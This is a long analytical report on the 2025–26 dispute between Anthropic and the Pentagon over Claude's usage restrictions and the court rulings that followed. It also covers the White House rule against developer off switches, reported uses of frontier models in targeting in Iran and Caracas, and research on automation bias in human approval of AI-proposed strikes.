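The dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. From December, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses, and the California court describes these exchanges as respectful throughout.

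Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

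Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including activity unrelated to defence.

The formal designation followed in letters dated March 3. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), it was the first applied to an American company. On March 4, two days after signing the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

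### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth made two designations under separate statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. On March 9 the company challenged the first in a federal district court in California and the second in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had punished the company without notice or a chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in § 3252, which covers an adversary who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. A company that openly insists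 on a contract term does none of these things. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity and conceded that no statute authorised it.

Lin's account of how the government's reasons changed matters most for enforcement. In mid-March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic then explained that it had no means of doing so, and a week later Michael dropped the claim from his next declaration. The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build its "moral and policy judgments" into the next version of the model. Lin replied that many suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update, and that nothing suggested Anthropic would. But the government was also describing, in hostile terms, what a developer does when it trains a model to refuse something, and the difference is whether the customer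 knows about it.

On April 8 the appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the other designation and refused to suspend it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In early June the Pentagon reviewed its designation and upheld it, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026).

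On September 25 Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for the designation, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported. Katsas wrote that Hegseth had stayed within his authority, because balancing the risks of new technology was part of his job. The risk that the majority recognised was the continued integration of Claude into the Pentagon's information systems, by the Pentagon itself or by its contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Henderson's objection was that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. (The Clearinghouse's summary has her arguing that it did, which must be a slip, since that would support the majority.)

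The two rulings can both stand, partly because the statutes differ. The definition in § 4713 covers manipulation by any person, while § 3252 requires an adversary. But the judges also seem to disagree about how much a loss of trust can justify. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier were enough to establish a risk, according to Bloomberg Government. Lin has the better argument. Every frontier model is unpredictable, so if the government only has to add distrust, the secretary can exclude any developer that argues with him. The majority is right that judges are badly placed to assess black-box models. But that is a reason for caution about all such models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than others.

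Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required. Frazier criticised the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. The request was apparently still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it. Since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases.

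For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own information systems and out of its contractors' work on them. The California ruling protects Anthropic's other business, including unrelated business with defence companies. Neither court could have made the Pentagon accept the two restrictions, and Anthropic did not ask them to.

### Should a company have a veto?

In his memo, Michael wrote that by restricting lawful operations Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto". There is a serious argument for this objection, whatever anyone's motives. Elected leaders, unlike company executives, answer to voters for how the military fights. Commanders also need to know before an operation that their tools will work during it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier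 of something mission-critical reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and filed the only outside brief that the appeals court's docket marks as supporting the Pentagon. Filers on Anthropic's side included 149 former judges, former service secretaries, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

The Pentagon's best evidence comes from a meeting on December 4, 2025, where, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Lin treats this as an offer to relax the rules, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. Both descriptions can be true. But a ship's crew that needed an exception to let a model fire at incoming missiles would not have time to call the company. If Michael's account is accurate, the arrangement was a bad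 one, and Anthropic would have done better to agree on exceptions in advance, such as one for missile defence.

The fixed ban is easier to defend. Amodei wrote to Michael in January that Anthropic's proposals "arise from our understanding of how these particular models behave". A supplier that limits its product to uses the product can handle reliably is not vetoing military decisions. This argument works well for autonomous weapons, where Anthropic's objection is about reliability. It works less well for surveillance, where Anthropic also objects to what the law allows and so substitutes its judgment for that of Congress. But any supplier may do that by declining to sell, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

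Refusing to sell would give a developer more leverage if it alone had a good enough model, because the Pentagon would then have to accept its terms or do without. The Pentagon was closer to that position in 2025, when Claude was ahead of its rivals on classified networks, than in May 2026, when eight companies had agreements. The veto argument gives the Pentagon good reason to want several suppliers and to refuse terms it dislikes, but it does not justify punishing a company's other customers.

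Someone still has to check whether units keep to the limits, but it doesn't have to be the developer. An inspector who reports to Congress could examine the prompts, approvals and strike reports but have no power to halt an operation. This would meet most of the Pentagon's objection, and the inspector would catch more breaches than a developer who can't see the prompts.

### The White House rule against off switches

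On June 5 the White House turned the Pentagon's complaint into general policy. Under section 2(c) of its memorandum, NSPM-11, agencies must ensure that no company is able to "prevent use" of AI that troops depend on, to switch it off or weaken it, or to change it significantly, "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". It is unclear whether approval can excuse all of these capabilities or only modification. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reported the more lenient reading, under which a company may disable a system if the government agrees. On either reading, the rule covers what a company is able to do, so a developer with an off switch has a problem even if it never uses it.

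The rule affects each means of enforcement differently:

- Trained refusals probably comply if the Pentagon knew about them when it accepted the model, because the developer changes nothing afterwards.
- A classifier that only flags requests complies. One that blocks them can "prevent use", and the developer may need approval whenever it adds a new kind of request to the list.
- Control of the servers conflicts most directly, because whoever runs them can turn them off.
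- Cleared staff and audits don't conflict, as long as they only observe and report.
- A right to end the contract is a legal power to withdraw the system. The Pentagon could make it acceptable by requiring a long handover period.

Claude Gov, as Anthropic described it in court, already meets this standard. Anthropic can't reach the model after delivery, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. OpenAI, which replaced Anthropic after the Pentagon blacklisted it, has an arrangement that fits much less well. OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over its safety stack and can update its classifiers, which is the technical control that section 2(c) forbids. It says this control makes its red lines more enforceable than Anthropic's.

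As a compromise, OpenAI could submit important changes to its classifiers to the Pentagon for approval, and the Pentagon could run a copy of the system that OpenAI can't turn off. OpenAI would still know what its safeguards did, but it could no longer tighten them on its own when it discovered a new kind of misuse. OpenAI's contract predates the memorandum by three months, but the Pentagon may not need to reopen it to reduce OpenAI's control, because the memorandum allows agencies to use "contractual clauses or other means".

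The government is unlikely to become completely independent of developers. The memorandum also requires AI to be "steerable", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. For a frontier model, this shaping happens largely in training, which the developer does. The government can prevent a developer from changing a model already delivered, but it still needs the developer's help to get a better one.

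Section 3(b) instructs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, which puts pressure on developers who resist. Agencies can end a contract for default, when the supplier is at fault, or for convenience, which requires no fault. If an agency makes a temporary exception, for instance for testing or an urgent operation, its head must report it in writing to two of the president's senior assistants within 30 days. This requirement will discourage most officials from making an exception for a company the president has publicly attacked.

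A working classifier blocks every request of the kind it recognises, so an official who disagreed with the red line could easily call the blocks a "pattern of conduct", though a single blocked request would hardly count as one.

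## What have frontier models already done in military operations and weapons?

The US military has used frontier models in targeting in at least one war. The Pentagon confirmed in a court filing about a power plant that it had used xAI's Grok this way. Most public information about the use of Claude in the same war, and in the raid that seized Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters.

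| Case | On the record | From unnamed sources only | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude in the Maduro raid, January 2026** | Nothing about its use | Use during the operation itself | Unknown; role 1 would fit |
| **Claude in the Iran war, from February 2026** | Claude is part of Palantir's software for the Pentagon | Help in planning strikes | Role 2, or role 3 for Maven as a whole |
| **Grok in the Iran war** | Use in Maven, including for targeting | Nothing further | At least role 1 |

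### The raid on Caracas

American forces captured Maduro and his wife on January 3, 2026, in an operation that included bombing several sites in Caracas. No Americans died, but Cuba and Venezuela said that dozens of their soldiers and security personnel did. In February the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir (republished in To Vima, 2026). Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cited two sources who also said the military had used Claude, both in preparing for the raid and during it.

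Neither outlet established what Claude did in the raid. The military had earlier used it to analyse satellite imagery and intelligence, so its most likely use was role 1, for instance summarising reports as they came in. Even that could have affected a strike, since aircraft were bombing the city at the time. The Journal's sources said the military accessed Claude through Palantir, while Axios reported that it was unclear whether that partnership was involved. Anthropic would not comment on any specific operation, and the Pentagon declined to comment. There is better evidence that the raid helped cause the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon than there is about how the military used Claude in it.

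### What Maven does and what a language model adds

The Maven Smart System brings the military's data together on an on-screen map. In 2024, the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Image-recognition models search satellite and drone footage and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. These models do one task each and are not frontier models.

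Suppose one of them puts a box around the truck in the wood. An officer clicks on the box, and Maven lists the aircraft and batteries that could strike it, with the distance, the fuel needed and the time to impact. It can also rank them. The officer picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims the number doubles every six months, and CSIS infers from this that Maven had roughly 80,000 users when CSIS wrote its analysis.

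Maven did most of this before it included a language model. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, said language models can help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and work out possible courses of action. He said they can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the image-recognition models, which might show, for example, that the same truck moves between three woods every second night. Palantir's software has tools that let staff ask questions about uploaded documents, build assistants that use a unit's own data, and create automated functions without writing code.

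Claude was the first frontier model on classified networks, and CSIS credits it with powering Maven's language functions. In March 2026, three people familiar with the system told the Washington Post that Maven, using Claude, was helping to find and prioritise targets in Iran in real time. Two of them said most parts of the military used the two together daily, according to The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a shortened version of the Post's report. They also said the military would keep using Claude, which the Pentagon had just banned, until it had a replacement.

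Accounts of how close Claude came to selecting targets differ:

- Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes it as scanning and summarising documents.
- Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) relies on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who says that Claude helps to synchronise Maven's other parts. On this account it does not recommend targets directly.
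- The New York Times (2026) agrees that Claude "does not directly create targets" but reported that it works with Maven to identify points of interest.
- The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites the Washington Post on hundreds of suggested targets, with coordinates and priorities, and The Guardian on recommended weapons and an automated check of the legal grounds for a strike.

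The last account describes Maven as a whole, so it can be true even if Claude only summarised documents. The New York Times' description is the strongest evidence about Claude itself. A "point of interest" that staff then examine as a possible target is close to a proposed target, which would put Claude in role 2. Defense One also argues that Claude is an add-on because Maven's main functions are older than any language model. That is a good reason to think Maven could work without Claude, but it isn't evidence of what Claude did after it was added.

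### More than 1,000 targets in a day

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on February 28, 2026, and American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. The available figures suggest that the increase came from image recognition rather than the language model, and that Maven could have handled the first day without Claude. An unnamed official told Katrina Manson of Bloomberg that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it five times faster again. This is in line with Manson's figures of about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 after.

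After a target has been handled on a screen, somebody still has to fly an aircraft to it or fire a missile at it. Much of the analysis for the first day had also been done beforehand. Central Command keeps a list of targets in Iran that American analysts have compiled over decades, and Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the "preselected lists" behind the opening strikes. By April 9 the total had passed 13,000 targets, according to the Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* (2026), an average of about 320 a day, or a third of the first day's number.

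In July Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). If the models had kept finding good new targets, they would have refilled the list, although Iran also has a limited number of launchers and depots. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

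Cooper said in March that his forces in this campaign were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to make decisions faster than the enemy could react. Senior officials also said that the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). The most specific statement about a frontier model came from Stanley, who wrote that American forces had used Grok to help deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" in the first four days, according to C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026). He said that Grok was deployed in Maven for missions that included targeting, but he did not explain what operators did with it. He also said that Maven's users on the top-secret network used AI to process nearly two billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model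 reads and writes) a day, or up to six million pages.

The timing of this claim is odd. Two weeks before the war, Axios reported that Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, later said that adding other models to such systems took a lot of work. Engineers may have installed Grok just in time for the war, or Stanley may have credited Grok with what Maven as a whole achieved.

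The government had a reason to stress Grok's importance in the filing, because it was asking a judge to dismiss a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power xAI's data centres. *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP report in Arab News, took the filing as confirmation that the military had used Grok in the strikes. The filing is good evidence that Grok was in Maven by June, but weaker evidence about its role in the war's first four days.

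### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

The school building once belonged to the Iranian military base next to it and was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplied the data on the site, apparently missed the change, according to preliminary findings described by Defense One. Kaine's letter cites public reporting that one analyst had questioned the agency's assessment as early as 2019.

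Commanders also had a later chance to catch the mistake. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that information about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Common Dreams, summarising CNN's original report, attributes this to three sources. Two sources told CNN that commanders did so for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

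Whether AI contributed is more disputed. O'Connor notes that press reports citing American officials name over-reliance on AI as a factor, along with old intelligence and ignored warnings. Defense One argues that Maven let targeting run faster than people could validate it. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people alone. They say the site was a fixed target on the prewar list and that reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Reviewers who noticed anything unusual could have requested a software comparison of old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

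Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation, because even people who disagree about AI's role accept it. The reported warnings come from CNN's unnamed sources but are consistent with the other evidence. There is little evidence that AI was to blame, and no public account shows that a language model put the school on the target list or confirmed it as a target. The argument that speed contributed to the mistake is stronger. A commander who wants to hit 1,000 targets on the first day has a reason to skip a second check, and software that can process that many makes the plan feasible. If that happened here, Maven contributed to the mistake indirectly.

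Albergotti also argues that AI would probably have avoided the error, because an internet search or a scan of Iranian business listings would have turned up the school. A model with web access and an instruction to look for civilians might well have found it, but one that used only the targeting database would have repeated the database's error. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and therefore don't get them. Commanders who bypassed the warnings in their databases could also have bypassed a warning from a model.

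People seem to have proposed this target. Maven may have ranked it and matched it with a missile (role 3 on the six-role scale), but the published accounts do not establish that. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### The unfinished inquiry

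The Pentagon could settle much of this by completing its assessment of the strike damage, which normally has three stages. Analysts finished the first two within a week, and the results indicated that the United States had hit the school. The DIA almost always performs the third, a full review of the imagery and other intelligence, but Cohen reported that nobody had ordered it by early July.

A general from outside Central Command investigated separately and submitted an initial report in April, which Central Command then kept. One American official told CNN that this investigation replaced the third stage, and that the delay arose because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Another source said the Pentagon was "in damage control". About a year earlier, a DIA review had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear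 sites, and the agency's director later lost his job.

In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. Trump told Fox News that month, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." The Pentagon had still released nothing by November 26, according to O'Connor. The New York Times reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data software were to blame, so the findings may well show whether AI was at fault.

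### Drone swarms and voice commands

There is much less evidence of frontier models being used in weapons than in headquarters. The Pentagon's contest for voice-commanded drone swarms shows what some developers were willing to attempt. Axios reported that in February xAI was the only frontier developer bidding for the whole system, while OpenAI's models were to be used only to translate spoken commands. A bid does not show that a weapon works, or at what point a person would have to approve a strike.

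The role of such a swarm depends heavily on the commander's order. If the order is "hit the truck at the north edge of the wood", the commander has selected the target, and the software only has to send a drone (role 4). If the order is "clear the wood of launchers", the software or the drones have to find the targets, which is role 6 unless each strike needs approval first. A model that only translates orders into instructions can handle either one, so OpenAI's narrow part in the contest would have limited its own model's work but not how autonomous the swarm could be.

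Palantir has published examples that connect language models to drone data. In one, from a March 2026 blog post that CSIS describes, Maven passed detections from drone sensors to an AI agent, which produced insights and recommended next steps. In another, users could question an agent about objects that an outside image-recognition system had found. Both examples stop at analysis and advice, so they fall in roles 1 to 3. Palantir sells the software, and it did not present the examples as records of real operations.

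### Ukraine and Russia

Frontier models have contributed little to the most autonomous weapons in today's wars. In Ukraine, drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to a CSIS paper on defining autonomy. A single small attack drone can need three to six people: a pilot, someone to watch the sensors and enemy jamming, an engineer to prepare the explosive, and a commander to decide on the strike. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of about 400 types. Any task that software takes over frees up scarce soldiers, and a drone is more valuable if it can finish its attack after losing its link to the pilot.

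Drones in Ukraine already routinely carry narrow AI that recognises targets and helps with navigation. Typically, a pilot steers towards a tank and marks it on the screen, then a small program tracks the shape from frame to frame and guides the drone through the last few hundred metres. Under US definitions this is a semi-autonomous weapon, because an operator selected the tank. The program can run on a cheap chip. It can't read a radio intercept or a written report, but this job doesn't require that.

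Russia's V2U drone reportedly chooses its own targets, which would put it in role 6. CSIS says no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, by which it means a drone that receives only a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target and decides how to strike it. A drone could select and hit a target by itself without meeting that definition, for instance if people planned its route. The V2U is therefore evidence that role 6 may already exist in combat without any frontier model.

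Orchestration software is also more developed in Ukraine than in most places. Volunteers began the Delta system in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send through a chatbot, and it tracks whose drone is where. Russia is building an equivalent, Svod, and its drone units already use another system, Glaz/Groza.

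The US Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, told senators that Delta links every drone, sensor and "shooting platform" in one network, while American systems remain fragmented. Delta's AI analyses live video, which is closer to roles 1 and 2 than to the V2U's role. The Ukrainian or Russian army could add a frontier model to such software far more easily than to a small drone, but CSIS does not describe one in Delta or its Russian counterparts.

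### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon wants to close that gap in drones. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent reported that a November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027, as the date for the command's initial operating capability, when it can begin work. The planning team, Project Agincourt, was due to give the services direction on robotics careers by December 4 and has until the end of December to consult Congress about the command's powers.

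The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the existing Pentagon body for drones, started in late 2025 with $225 million, and its budget request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion. CSIS wants the group to form the basis of the new command and build one program to orchestrate every service's drones.

The memo's mission statement concerns large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems and does not mention frontier models. But a frontier model connected to a shared program could reach many kinds of drones without being installed on each one.

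### The highest documented role

Good public evidence supports role 3 at most for a frontier model in military operations, and that evidence is about the whole Maven system, which ranked targets and recommended weapons in Iran while Claude was part of it. For Claude by itself, the reporting supports role 2 at most. The statement about Grok confirms that it helped with targeting but does not specify a role.

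Role 4 is close, because Maven can already pass on a fire order once a person has approved the target. A language model could easily write that order, but none of the accounts of Iran or Caracas shows that one did. They also don't describe any strike without human approval. (Defense One writes that Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets, which overstates Directive 3000.09.)

A company's test on a range or a classified operation could go further than any of these operations. The public learned of Grok's part in the Iran strikes only because the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over gas turbines in Mississippi. A model could operate in role 4 for a long time before the public learned of it through a similar chance disclosure.

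## Does a person who approves an AI-proposed strike really decide it?

A person who approves an AI-proposed strike really decides it only if they could have found a mistake and could have refused. In role 4, only the officer's approval of each target separates the system from one that strikes by itself, and Directive 3000.09 sets no minimum time or effort for that approval. The system still formally counts as role 4 if the officer approves forty proposals without reading them.

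To really decide whether to strike the truck in the wood, the officer needs:

- time to look at the footage, and to ask for more if it is unclear
- information that does not come from the system itself, such as the raw video
- enough knowledge of launchers, lorries and the system's usual mistakes to recognise a bad proposal
- freedom to refuse without taking the blame for slowing the operation down

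Even with an hour to review a proposed strike, an officer who sees only the model's summary can check that it makes sense but cannot confirm that the truck it describes is a launcher. A longer explanation from the model may not help much. A post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law and policy blog argues that people cannot properly understand how such "black box" systems reach their recommendations.

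### Automation bias

Even an officer who has the footage may trust the model over it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. An officer makes an error of commission if they approve a strike on the truck because the model labelled it a launcher, although the footage shows logs on the back. They make an error of omission if they overlook a real launcher because the model gave no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment.

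Both tendencies have contributed to deaths. In the 2003 Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system mistakenly engaged friendly aircraft, including a British Tornado. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* notes that investigators and scholars have linked these incidents to automation bias. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

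### Experiments with simulated targets

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In two experiments, 558 people controlled a simulated armed drone. They briefly saw eight pictures marked as friend or foe, then decided from memory whether to fire at a target. A humanlike robot then gave its opinion, and participants could change their decision. The researchers warned them that the robot could be wrong but didn't tell them that its advice was random.

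Participants almost always kept their first choice when the robot agreed with it, but reversed it about two thirds of the time when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent on first choices to about 50 per cent on final choices, which is also what they would have scored by always following the robot's advice. They had almost no independent information to check the advice against, only a brief memory, so the experiment doesn't show how an officer who can replay the video would decide.

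*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to identify aircraft as their own military's or an enemy's, using the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. In most rounds they then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could revise their answer. People who knew almost nothing about AI leaned slightly towards distrusting it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among the best informed. A short introductory course on AI could therefore make officers worse at reviewing AI-proposed strikes than no course at all.

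In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 young civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets did much better. When the AI's advice was wrong, they switched to it about 8 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent for the civilians, after the researchers adjusted for skill at the task, knowledge of AI and other differences. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested rather than still in testing. The description made little difference to the civilians.

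The study probably overstates how often both groups rejected correct AI advice. It reports a rate of about 45 per cent of trials, which would also be a serious problem. The cadets did 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of these, or roughly 520, came with AI advice. The study counts 516 trials, so it seems to have included rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Counting this way would also make the figures for wrong advice somewhat too low.

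It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Their training may have helped, but so may West Point's selection of students. The researchers had also surveyed the public earlier, in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

### From the experiment to the headquarters

None of these three studies tested serving officers in a war or used a language model as the adviser. Their test conditions also differed from those in a real headquarters in ways that could matter more than who took part.

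In all three experiments, people gave their own answer before they heard the machine's. An officer using Maven sees a yellow box around the truck from the start and never forms an opinion without it, which probably makes it harder to disagree. The machine's advice in the experiments was also wrong much of the time, whereas a fielded system should be right far more often. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has approved 300 real launchers in a row is therefore badly prepared to notice when the system mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher.

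Other differences suggest that officers in war would make fewer errors than Holbrook's participants. Officers have colleagues to ask, and they know that the people on the screen are real. Holbrook's team showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and told them to treat the simulation as real, but nobody could die in it. Experience may not protect officers much, however. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

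Unlike a picture of an aircraft, a language model can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer, and an officer may mistake these for evidence. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute doubts that people checking such a model's work can catch every mistake. "'Human-in-the-loop' is not always a meaningful mitigation," she says in *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*. An experiment could test this by giving serving intelligence officers a language model's target reports, some with known errors, and measuring how many of the errors they caught.

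### Eighty-six seconds

American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. A single approver working for 24 hours without a break would have had 86 seconds for each target, and ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes. Maven can reportedly process 5,000 targets a day. If the same ten teams had to approve that many, they would have less than three minutes for each.

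Steven Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, made a similar calculation in *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel held about three months into the war. He estimated roughly seventy seconds per target and asked whether that is enough time for anyone to question how old the information is.

This arithmetic may be misleading because it leaves out any checking done before the day of the strike. Militaries distinguish deliberate targets, which staff nominate and vet in advance, from dynamic targets, which appear during the fighting. Most of the first day's targets probably came from lists prepared before the war. If staff have spent weeks working on a target, a commander can approve it in a minute without being careless.

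But a long review beforehand can also weaken the final one, because each reviewer can assume that an earlier one checked. Jack Shanahan, a former senior Air Force officer who worked on Project Maven early on, told the same panel that the school in Minab was probably a deliberate target and that commanders probably approved it very quickly because it was on the standing list. He stressed that he had few facts and was relying on 36 years of experience. Analysts had had about ten years to notice that the building had become a school, so if he is right, lack of time was not the main problem.

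Time matters more for dynamic targets, which have no existing file. If a drone finds a truck that may leave at any moment, nominating and approving it as a target can take less than ten minutes, according to Shanahan. He also said that in every American war, people start asking for more targets about two weeks into the target list. The daily number of strikes may be lower by then, but more of the targets are new. At an average of 320 strikes a day, one approver would have four and a half minutes for each, which could be less adequate for trucks found that day than 86 seconds for depots that analysts had studied for years.

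### Lavender

The best-known dispute over hasty approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Lavender is not a frontier model, but it had role 2, proposing targets. Abraham (2024) reported in +972 magazine that the army had used it to mark tens of thousands of people, and that early in the war officers had sweeping permission to adopt its lists without checking why it had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm that the target was a man.

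Lavender reportedly picked the wrong person about 10 per cent of the time. At that rate, if it marked 30,000 people, it marked about 3,000 of them by mistake, and checking the target's sex would have caught only the women among those 3,000.

The Israeli military replied that the system's output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes the reply as saying that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds that the two accounts agree that the machine's assessment comes first but differ over whether anyone properly analyses it before a strike. The accounts could both be accurate, because the military described what its rules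 require and the magazine's source described what people did.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. The twenty-second figure is best treated as one officer's account of one period, not as the army's normal practice. But if commanders did set a confidence level and officers then approved everyone above it, the commanders decided how many mistakes to accept, and nobody decided whether to strike each particular person.

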